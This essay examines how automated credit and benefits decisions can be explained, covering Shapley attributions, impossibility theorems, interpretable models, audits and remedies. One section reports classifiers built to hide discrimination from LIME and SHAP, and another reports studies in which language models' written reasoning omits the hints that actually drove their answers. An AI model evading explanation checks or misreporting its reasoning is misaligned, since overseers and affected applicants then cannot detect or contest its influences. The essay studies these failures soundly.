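Even an exact calculation can give different reasons for the same decision, depending on a choice that the applicant never sees. Suppose a model starts everyone at 70 points, deducts 20 for a late rent payment, and ignores late phone bills, although the file records both. Among 100 applicants, eight were late with both, two only with the rent, two only with the phone bill, and 88 with neither. An applicant who was late with both scores 50, which is 18 points below the average of 68, and the bank wants to use Shapley values to divide that gap between the two late payments.

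To do this, the software has to estimate her score when it has only one of the facts. If it knows only about the phone bill, it has to fill in the rent somehow. One option is to use the rent records of all applicants, 10% of whom paid late. The estimate stays at 68, so the phone bill gets no share. The other option is to use only applicants who were also late with the phone bill. Eight of those ten paid their rent late, so the estimate drops to 54, and the phone bill gets some of the blame:

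| Input | Filled in from all applicants | Filled in from similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late rent | −18 | −11 |
| Late phone bill | 0 | −7 |
| Total | −18 | −18 |

An explanation can describe the model's calculation or what each fact reveals about the likely score, and both choices are defensible. But if an applicant's file includes a late phone bill that belongs to somebody else, the second kind of explanation may lead her to spend weeks correcting a record that the model never used. The first kind is better for her, and it also fits the EU court's demand for the principles "actually applied". A regulator might prefer the second, because it can show that a postcode is standing in for ethnicity even when ethnicity is not an input.

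Under the first choice, the software combines facts from different applicants and so creates files that hardly occur in reality, such as one with a late rent payment and a perfect phone record. A complex model may produce erratic results for such files because its training data contained few of them, and those results then affect the explanation of an ordinary case.

Suppose a second model deducts the 20 points for a late phone bill and doesn't use the rent. It gives the same score as the first model to 96 of the 100 applicants, including this one. Under the first choice, its explanation attributes the deduction only to the phone bill. The bank may have picked between the two models almost by chance, but its pick determines which record the applicant has to check.

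### Methods that disagree

Attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found this when it compared six post-hoc methods on eight models and four real datasets. It also found that practitioners had no principled way of dealing with such conflicts. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which examines the same problem in text-summarisation software, reports that the experts in the earlier research resorted to arbitrary heuristics.

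Two explanation methods can disagree about a decision and both be correct. On the loan scorecard, each missed payment lowers the score by 12 points, and applicants have an average of 0.25 missed payments. For an applicant with none, SHAP gives this input +3, because it compares her with the average applicant. A method that reports the effect of a small change gives −12, because one missed payment would lower her score by that much. Applicants who see only a number beside "missed payments" cannot tell which of these it means.

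One response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This would keep a bank from sending out conflicting explanations, but agreement is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can be wrong in the same way. *Let's Agree to Disagree* explores explaining a text in segments instead of all at once.

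A bank with conflicting explanations of a decision can send the one that is hardest to dispute, as it can with counterfactuals. A rule that fixes the explanation method in advance would prevent this, but it could not ensure that the method was faithful to the model.

### Models built to look harmless

In 2020 the computer scientist Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could hide discrimination from the explanation methods LIME and SHAP. They built classifiers that discriminated against people in real cases, while LIME and SHAP attributed the results to harmless inputs. Both methods work by testing a model on altered files, many of which look unlike anything a real applicant would submit. A model can treat these artificial files differently from real ones, so that the explanation accurately describes only how it treats the artificial files.

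This demonstration does not show that companies do this, but it does mean that an explanation from the deployer's own software is weak evidence in a discrimination dispute, because the deployer controls both the model and the test. An auditor would do better to compare outcomes for real applicants from different groups.

### What the impossibility results prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) presents the most general finding against feature attribution. It concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each input gets the same share as it would alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method.

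Suppose someone wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, and has only the attribution to go on. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it is no. Both are worst cases over all the models that the bank might have. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for complete and linear methods

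$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, while always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. By the theorem, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than such guesses.

Two models that use only income can give an applicant the same attribution even though a rise in income would help her under one and hurt her under the other. Suppose both models give 45 points to an applicant who earns €30,000, and both give applicants 58 points on average. At €32,000, the first model would give her 50 points and the second 40. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the gap between her score and the average, so income's share is −13 in both models. The general proof uses the same idea. One can change a model far from the applicant's file to give the attribution any desired value,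 without changing the model's behaviour near her file.

The theorem applies only to models flexible enough for such changes, including most neural networks but not linear scorecards. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions could still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 cases per network. They used the attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

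These experiments tested only neural networks, and the ones for tabular data were small, so the results don't establish how SHAP performs on the decision-tree models that many organisations use for such data. They do undermine a common way of reading SHAP values. A positive value doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the score, and a value of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect.

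*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later proved that attributions to single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can succeed. For example, the methods disagree about how to divide the 18 points for the two late payments between rent and phone bill, but both give −18 to "late payments" as a group. The applicant would then know to check both records.

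Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and answering it by running the model on altered files. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. By the same formula, testing a single input takes about five runs. Finding out whether an applicant would have got a loan without a missed payment takes only one, with the missed payment removed from her file. None of the impossibility results prevents the bank from doing this. The answer is faithful to the model because it is the model's own output, but it does not explain how the missed payment affected the decision.

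### Whether accuracy comes at the cost of explanation

The guidelines add that an explanation might also be unavailable because making a system more accurate may make it less explainable, and vice versa. *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, likewise says that a lender may lose some predictive edge by using a simpler algorithm. If this is right, demanding explanations could lead to more wrong decisions.

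The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic of this view, argued in a 2019 article that a post-hoc explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. They claim that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data, and that researchers have built interpretable neural networks for images without losing accuracy. For high-stakes decisions, their principle is to use an interpretable model "if possible" instead of explaining a black box. This principle is also qualified, but the qualifier applies to the choice of model, before there is a decision to explain.

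The claim about tables has good support. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older comparison in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, and recommends starting with the simple ones. A more flexible option is the generalised additive model, which gives each input a curve instead of a single weight and adds up the results. Income might add ten points between €20,000 and €30,000 but almost nothing above €60,000, and a customer could read this off a chart. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared models of this kind with black boxes in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* and concluded that tabular data involve no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

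Larger benchmarks are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) rated models on how often they beat each other across many datasets. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model, came between the best black boxes and the linear models:

| Model | Interpretable | Rating | Average gap to the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | No | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | No | 1,532 | 8.3% |
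| EBM | Yes | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | Yes | 919 | 30.6% |

A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons, according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), which uses the same rating system. RealMLP should therefore beat the EBM about 83% of the time. The ratings count a narrow win the same as a large one, so the last column is more useful for judging what interpretability costs. If the gap applied directly to wrong decisions, a lender whose EBM made 100 mistakes could expect about 86 from the best model for its data. (The benchmark's error measures are not simple counts of mistakes, so this is only a rough guide.)

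Black boxes have improved since 2021, when Rudin and her colleagues could fairly say that most algorithms did about equally well on tables. That is no longer true of the best ones. The current leaders are tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables. A bank can give such a network its past cases together with a new application and get a prediction without training its own model. In the TabArena results that *TabAbax* (2026) reports, the top model has a rating of 1,957 and LightGBM has 1,411. LightGBM's average gap to the best result has roughly doubled, to 17.1%.

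The averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. On three of the datasets, logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored within 0.04 of XGBoost, a black box made of decision trees. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974. A single decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932 on that dataset, so the low score came more from the linear formula than from interpretability itself. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate, but stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *Transparent AI* (2025) also says that gaps are likely to be larger for data with very many inputs and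 subtle patterns.

A deployer also cannot tell beforehand which interpretable model will work best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were consistently strong at predicting quantities. No method was reliably best at choosing between two categories, such as whether or not a borrower will repay, and a dataset's characteristics did not help to predict which method would do best. Methods that aim for very compact models also took significantly longer to train. A lender that finds one scorecard inaccurate has therefore not shown that it needs a black box.

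The guidelines' claim holds for some data but not for others, and a deployer can check its own case by training both kinds of model on its own data. The deployer should also count the mistakes that remain after people have complained, since benchmarks count only the initial mistakes. Suppose a black box wrongly refuses 80 of 1,000 applicants and an EBM wrongly refuses 90. If the EBM's clear reasons help 25 of the 90 get their refusals reversed, while the black box's vague reasons help only 10 of the 80, the EBM leaves 65 people wrongly refused and the black box leaves 70.

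### Reasons written by a language model

A large language model can write reasons for its decisions, but those reasons may not describe how it reached them. A benefits office might give a model an applicant's letter and a caseworker's notes and receive a refusal with two fluent paragraphs of justification. The model generates these paragraphs like any other text, by producing likely words one after another, without using a record of how it reached the refusal. If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, that text can influence the answer, but so can material in the prompt.

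Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by adding something to the prompt that ought to be irrelevant. In 2023 experiments summarised in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models picked answers based on superficial cues and then wrote rationalisations for them. Other researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The models could still reach the correct answer, so the written steps did not always produce it.

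In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, repeated the first kind of test on models trained to reason at length. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, its researchers added hints about the answer to the prompts and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have seen no sign that the hint had decided the answer.

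The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary test questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one thing is larger than another, then "yes" again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be a rationalisation. Models that reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

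*Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys this research, also reports that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others in one comparison, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. The survey distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect from the reasoning what influenced a model. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. Suppose the benefits model refuses an applicant both because her income is over the limit and because a caseworker described her as "difficult". A letter that mentions only her income contains nothing false, but she has no way to discover the second influence.

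Some evidence suggests that a model's working text is more faithful than its final answer, so a deployer that stores only the answer may be discarding the better evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Results also depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges an influence, since a text can mention a hint without stating that the model relied on it. This makes percentages from different studies hard to compare.

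The research organisation METR argued in 2025 that stated reasoning can be highly informative despite these gaps. This is plausible for difficult problems, where a model has to write down intermediate steps to succeed. But a model can use a hint without working anything out, so it can easily leave the hint out of its stated reasoning. The influences that matter most in a discrimination complaint, such as a foreign name or a remark about someone's manner, are more like hints than difficult problems.

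The benefits office could check for such an influence by removing the caseworker's remark and running the case again. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the office would have to run both versions many times. If the model refused the applicant in 70 of 100 runs with the remark and in 40 of 100 without it, the remark clearly mattered. That would be a strong reason to reconsider her case, even though nobody could tell whether the original refusal would have happened without the remark.

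### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid these uncertainties by examining a model's internal calculations. Some redesign tabular models so that part of the calculation is readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last step of such models with one that makes every prediction a weighted average of past results. On 55 datasets, their models performed about as well as other tabular foundation models. A bank using such a model could tell a reviewer that a loan refusal rests mainly on, say, 12 earlier borrowers, eight of whom defaulted.

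The reviewer could look at those 12 files and argue that the applicant differs from those borrowers. He would not learn why the model treated them as similar to her, because the network that computes that similarity is as opaque as before. The bank also couldn't show other people's files to the applicant, so this kind of explanation helps reviewers and auditors more than the person who was refused.

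Language models are harder to trace. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing an output back through the internal features that contributed to it. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not what the researchers found in the model.

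The researchers could also suppress or change an internal feature and observe whether the output changed. A change is much stronger evidence than the model's own explanation, because it shows that the feature played a part in that output. But they reported that the method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short prompts, it captured only a fraction of the calculation and took hours of human work, whereas a benefits file can run to dozens of pages.

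A trace of this kind can therefore support a specific suspicion better than it can rule one out. If researchers find a feature that responds to nationality, and suppressing it turns a refusal into an approval, the applicant has good evidence that nationality affected her case. If they find no such feature, one may still exist in the part of the calculation they did not capture.

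## What is owed when a decision cannot be explained

Suppose a man applies for housing benefit, and black-box software at the benefits office reads his payslips, bank records and job history and returns "not eligible". When he asks why, a caseworker tells him that nobody can say. The guidelines let the office offer traceability, auditability and communication about the system's capabilities instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. But "nobody can say" could mean at least four different things, and not all of them excuse the office.

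### Four meanings of "cannot"

In the strictest sense, a decision cannot be explained if no method could explain it, whatever model the office had used. This may be true of some tasks. The philosopher Scott Robbins points out in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025) that developers turned to machine learning for handwritten digits because nobody could write down rules for recognising them. He compares an explanation of such a model to a translation from a language that nobody can read, because nobody can judge how good either one is. Eligibility for a benefit is different, because legislators have already written down the criteria. The office can also change one fact in the man's file, run the model again and report the result.

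More often, "cannot" means that the office cannot explain the model it chose. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a distinction that Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and their co-authors draw between interpretable and explainable AI. An interpretable system makes decisions with a readable function, while an explainable one makes them with a black box and uses a readable function to approximate its outputs. If the qualifier "to the extent possible" covered black boxes that an office chose, the office could escape the duty to explain by buying one. It makes more sense to judge what was possible when the office was choosing a model, taking into account any accuracy it would have lost with a readable one.

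An office that says it cannot explain a decision may also mean that explanations cost too much. Robbins gives the computation that post-hoc methods need as one reason not to use them, but a file with a few dozen facts takes little computation. If the office refuses 10,000 people a year and tests 30 facts in each file at one second per run, it needs about 83 hours of computer time. Staff time is the larger expense. If checking each result and writing a letter takes 15 minutes, the office needs 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. It needs a tenth of that if only one person in ten asks for an explanation.

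The cost of explaining a decision should be considered under the separate clause that scales explicability to the context and the severity of an error. An office might reasonably send a standard letter about a weekend parking permit, but not about someone's rent. An office that calls explanations too expensive has usually counted only its own expenses and left out what an unnoticed error costs the claimant.

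The last meaning is that an explanation would help people game the system. People can do this only if the explanation names something they can change without affecting what the office is trying to find out, and the office doesn't check it. A borrower who pays off her debts after a refusal has not gamed the bank, because she is now a safer borrower. If the benefits office tells the man that his income is over the limit, he could exploit this only by hiding income, and the limit is public anyway.

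A fraud model might flag forms completed in under four minutes. If this became known, dishonest applicants would slow down, so it is useful to keep it secret. Filling in a form quickly is a reason to investigate, but not a ground for refusal. If an investigator then finds undeclared wages, the refusal letter can cite the wages without mentioning the four minutes. The risk of gaming can therefore justify withholding what prompted an investigation, but hardly ever the ground for a refusal. If an office cannot safely disclose a factor, it probably shouldn't refuse people because of it.

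### Who has to prove it

The man cannot prove that an explanation was possible, because he has never seen the model and has no means of testing it. The office has the evidence and chose the system, so it should have to prove its claim. Each meaning of "cannot" requires different evidence:

| The office's claim | What it should have to show | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| No method can explain the decision | Failed attempts with readable models and with reruns of the case | An independent expert with access to the data |
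| The chosen model cannot be explained | A comparison with readable models from before the purchase | An audit office |
| Explanations cost too much | Hours per explanation, alongside the harm from a wrong refusal | Anyone, if the office publishes the figures |
| Explanations would help cheats | The factor, how people could change it, and why checks would miss this | A court or data protection authority, in confidence |

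An office has to compare the software with readable models before buying it. If it waits until someone complains, it will already have paid for the software and trained its staff, and it will be reluctant to find an alternative.

In the EU, the qualifier is no longer much of an excuse for failing to explain decisions that software makes alone, because the Court of Justice has held that complexity does not relieve a controller of its duty to explain. The qualifier matters more when a caseworker takes part in the decision, at least until Article 86 of the AI Act takes effect.

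### Following the refusal through the records

The refusal rests on a mistake that the office does not know about. The man earns €1,300 a month, but his latest payslip also included €1,800 in back pay, and the software treated the total of €3,100 as his regular income.

When a decision cannot be explained, traceability gives the person affected the best chance of finding out how it was made. The expert group wanted organisations to document a system's data, how they gathered and labelled it, the algorithms, and the system's decisions, so that they could find out why a decision was wrong and prevent future mistakes. To help the person who received the wrong decision, somebody also has to look up that person's record and act on it.

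A useful record of the refusal would contain the facts as the software read them, the version of the model, the result, and the name of anyone who checked it before the letter went out. The system can record most of this automatically, while the supplier keeps the documents about training. If a caseworker shows the man the entry for his income, he will recognise the mistake at once. She can then enter €1,300 and run the model again. If the result changes to "eligible", she has corrected the refusal and explained it well enough for his purposes, even though nobody knows any more about how the model works.

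The version matters because suppliers update their models. If the office runs the corrected file on a newer model, the update, rather than the correction, may change the result. The man would still get his benefit, but the office would not know whether to look for others with the same problem. It can separate the two effects by running both the old and corrected files on the old model.

A record containing only a case number, a time and a result would be useless to him. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For systems like this one, these duties also start only in December 2027. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. A benefits office might therefore comply without recording the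 income figure its software used for the man. A dispute can also last much longer than six months. The Austrian woman who asked why she could not have a €10 phone contract was still in court more than five years later.

Even a complete record does little to reveal an unjustified rule. If the software wrongly treats everyone with irregular wages as well-off, the record will show correct facts followed by a refusal, and nothing in it will look like a mistake. Someone has to examine many cases together to find the problem.

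### What an audit finds

The European Commission considers auditability especially important in critical applications. A regulator, a national audit office, a supplier's consultants or the deciding office's own auditors might carry out an audit. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they need the deciding office's cooperation to get the files.

Suppose an auditor draws 500 of the year's 10,000 refusals at random and has experienced caseworkers decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the software's result. They find 40 wrong refusals, or 8%. The auditor can estimate that about 800 of the 10,000 are wrong, with a margin of error of roughly 240 either way. She then looks for what the 40 have in common:

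| Refusals in the sample | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a one-off payment on file | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Without one | 450 | 10 | 2% |
| All | 500 | 40 | 8% |

The audit found a serious fault without anyone having to explain the model, but it does not settle the man's case. His file had only a one in 20 chance of being in the sample. If it was not, the audit shows that a refusal like his is more likely wrong than right, but 20 of the 50 people with a one-off payment were correctly refused. He may not know that he belongs to this group, because he doesn't know that the back pay counted against him.

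The office could use the audit result to help him. About 1,000 of the year's refusals will involve a one-off payment, and about 600 of those will be wrong. If the office reopened those 1,000 cases, it would review a tenth of its refusals and reach three quarters of the errors. If it only has the supplier repair the software, later applicants with back pay will get correct decisions, but the man's wrong refusal will stand. An audit therefore gives people a remedy only if someone has a duty to reopen the cases it casts doubt on, and the 2019 paragraph on explicability contains no such duty.

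Poland's withdrawal of its profiling system, for instance, did not give anyone the training they had missed. The Dutch student finance agency is a more encouraging case. It had used a risk profile to select students for checks on whether they lived away from their parents. Investigations found that the selection indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and in 2024 the government announced that it would repay more than 10,000 people. They did not have to show that the agency had been wrong in their own case. Because the remedy covered the whole group, the government had to accept that it would also repay some students who had broken the rules.

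### What a general warning adds

The remaining substitute is to tell people what the system can do. The supplier tests the software and the office passes on the results. A statement that it is "92% accurate on refusals" would not help the man object, but a notice that it often misjudges people with one-off payments would give him a ground for objecting. The reviewer would also know to check his payslips first.

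The office can issue such a notice only after an audit has found the pattern, and the people who read it can prove a mistake only if somebody has kept the record of their case. The three substitutes therefore work best together. The office could send the notice to the 1,000 people concerned instead of putting it on a website. But if it has their payslips, it might as well reopen their cases itself, because some of them will not understand the notice and others will have given up.

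An audit is unlikely to detect an error that affects one person because of circumstances no one else shares. A general warning will not cover it, and checking the record will not reveal it, because the facts there are correct. An explanation might reveal the error, and a person who decides the case again might also find it.

### Whether the duty attaches to the system or the decision

Some philosophers think the guidelines require too much or apply the duty to the wrong thing. Robbins argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that explicability should be required of decisions, not of AI. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. It would be absurd to demand that all children be "explicable". An action needs an explanation when it can harm someone, whoever or whatever performs it.

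It follows that many uses of AI need no explanation. When software locks a credit card for suspected fraud, the customer confirms the purchase and the bank unlocks the card. Robbins also describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was about 30 seconds faster than human operators and was 93% accurate, compared with their 73%. He thinks banning it for lack of an explanation would be a mistake. He says it cannot cause harm, since an arrest it misses would have gone unrecognised without it too. That claim is too strong because, as he acknowledges in a footnote, operators may come to assume that there is no arrest unless the software reports one.

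The guidelines already reflect much of this by scaling explicability to the consequences of an error. Robbins would reply that once someone has specified which decisions need explanations, the principle is no longer about AI. He is right logically, but an office that replaces caseworkers with a black box loses reasons it used to have, so there is still a practical case for a rule about AI.

Robbins's more radical argument is that requiring explanations creates a catch-22. An explanation of a loan refusal is useful only to someone who can tell whether the reasons are acceptable. A bank can accept a refusal based on the applicant's debts and rent, for example, and should reject one based on her height and the ethnic make-up of her neighbourhood. But a bank that already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program, which would be explicable from the start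 and would make machine learning redundant. He concludes that any decision that requires an explanation should be made by hard-coded programs or by people.

This argument has two gaps. First, people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A bank may be sure that income and missed payments matter but have no idea whether a missed payment should lower the score by two points or 12. It can learn that from past loans and still end up with a scorecard that anyone can read. Second, a reviewer can recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. He can reject "height" without having considered every factor that might legitimately affect a loan.

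Robbins also sees a different purpose for explanations than the guidelines do. He assumes they exist to give the person who uses the system control over its output, so they should go to the bank employee. An applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio was too high may not be able to judge whether it justified a refusal, as he argues, but she can tell whether the ratio is correct. In another footnote, Robbins accepts that the ability to contest incorrect decisions is a separate ethical goal that can justify giving her the explanation. That goal was the expert group's main reason for having the principle.

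### Outputs that somebody can verify

In his 2025 paper, Robbins asks when an explanation would help, assuming the deployer can produce one. He separates outputs that somebody can verify from those that nobody can. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check with a biopsy, so the patient gains nothing ethically from learning which pattern in the image led to the result. A researcher might benefit from knowing the pattern, because an unexpected one could lead to a discovery about skin cancer.

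Nobody can verify that a candidate is "the best" for a job, because someone the company rejected might have been better. That leaves only the reasoning to evaluate, and Robbins thinks post-hoc methods cannot supply it. He compares them to asking an outside committee to guess the hiring committee's reasoning from the applications and the final choice, without speaking to its members. He proposes avoiding black boxes wherever a decision requires interpretability.

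A caseworker at the benefits office can establish the man's monthly income from a payslip and a phone call, but not his likelihood of committing fraud next year. The office can therefore make up for a missing explanation much more easily when its software decides questions of fact than when it makes predictions.

However, being able to verify an output helps only if someone does so, and the most harmful errors are often in outputs that nobody checks. Doctors biopsy moles that software classifies as cancerous, but they may send a patient home if it classifies the mole as harmless, and missing a cancer is more dangerous than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a bank learns which of its loan approvals were wrong, but not which of its rejections were.

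*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends approximate explanations, arguing that they can improve users' working understanding of a black box, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments on human reviewers give little general support to the claim about accuracy, and a clinician who can justify a decision more easily is not necessarily right more often. Even so, Robbins's conclusion that explainable AI has no ethical value goes too far. His committee analogy fits methods that guess at a model's reasoning, but not rerunning the model with one fact changed, which would be like going back to the hiring committee with an altered application.

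### When accuracy might be enough

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that in medicine proven accuracy can be enough without an explanation. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before answering it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. A less accurate model puts them at risk, so London calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer one because it is simpler, with no assurance of a benefit that makes up for its errors.

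Medical history gives this view some support. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. The explanation was convincing, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. Patients would have been better off if their doctors had given more weight to trial results and less to theory.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors may refuse to use a system they don't understand, in which case its accuracy helps nobody. Some doctors also don't need the highest accuracy. In one study they cite, a pathologist saw an AI system as a way to flag suspicious areas of an image, which the pathologist would then interpret. Their main objection is that an accurate output doesn't by itself make a patient healthier. That also depends on how doctors interpret the output, how patients respond and what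 insurers will pay for. A slightly less accurate model may therefore do more good if doctors can tell when to disregard it.

This shows that interpretability can be worth some loss of accuracy, but not that it usually is. A hospital could test whether the trade is worthwhile by comparing patients' health under both systems, which is the kind of evidence London asks for. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explainability. A doctor may catch a mistake by examining the patient or ordering another test, which an autonomous system cannot do.

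London's argument is about medicine, and it is much weaker when applied to the benefits office. Trials of aspirin measured whether people's pain went away. An office is likely to test its software against earlier decisions by caseworkers, so "95% accurate" may mean only that the software agrees with them 95% of the time, including when they were wrong. Patients can also decline a treatment, but the man cannot apply for housing benefit elsewhere.

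The cases also differ more basically, because the man is legally entitled to the benefit if his income is under the limit, and the office's good record with other applicants does not change that. A patient who gets the treatment with the best record has received the best anyone could offer on the evidence, even if it fails. Ordinary people seem to recognise some such difference. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

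### What the office could do instead

When the law sets out the conditions for a benefit, a simpler model is the obvious alternative. Robbins's case for hard-coded rules is strongest here, because legislators have already decided which considerations are acceptable. A simple program could still make the mistake about the back pay, but the letter would show "monthly income €3,100, limit €2,000", and the man would see what was wrong. This works only if the office sends that letter. The Polish ministry used simple rules but kept them secret.

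If the office keeps its black box, it could offer a fresh human decision to anyone who asks. Suppose 15% of the 800 people wrongly refused ask for one, along with 5% of the 9,200 rightly refused. Caseworkers would review 580 cases. If they catch nine out of ten mistakes, they would correct 108 and leave 692 people wrongly refused. Reopening the 1,000 cases that involve one-off payments would correct about 540. That is almost three times as many corrections per case reviewed, and it doesn't depend on who has the confidence to complain. The office needs both reviews on request and reopened cases, since the audit will not have found every kind of error.

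A stricter rule would reverse a refusal by default if the applicant objects and the office cannot state, within, say, four weeks, a ground that the applicant can check. The bank that unlocks a credit card when the customer confirms a purchase already follows a rule like this. The office would then bear the cost of refusals it cannot explain. In the worst case, it would pay all 580 people who objected, including 460 who were not entitled. At €400 each, those 460 payments would cost €184,000 a month. The total would rarely be that high, because a caseworker can usually find a valid ground for a correct refusal by looking at the applicant's income.

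Default reversal has risks for claimants as well. If the office later finds a ground for its decision and demands its money back, a poor household could end up in debt. A rule that lets people keep what they received in good faith would avoid this, at the taxpayer's expense. Some decisions are also too dangerous to reverse just because nobody can explain them. If a parole board's software is opaque, the board should set the software's result aside and decide the case itself rather than automatically release the prisoner.

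The last option is not to automate. The guidelines come close to requiring this when they discuss conflicts between their requirements. The expert group wrote that a system should not go ahead in a form that allows no ethically acceptable trade-off. But hiring enough caseworkers would be expensive, and applicants might wait months for a decision. For someone who is behind on the rent, that delay can be as harmful as a wrong refusal.

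The office could reduce the wait by letting the software approve applications but not refuse them. Someone who gets the benefit seldom needs an explanation. If the software approves 70% of applications, caseworkers decide only the other 30%, and each refusal will come from a person who can give a reason. Wrong approvals would still cost money, so the office would have to check a sample of the approvals. The greater danger is that caseworkers would assume the software had already rejected every application that reached them. To prevent that, the office could mix in some applications the software would have approved and track how often caseworkers refuse them.
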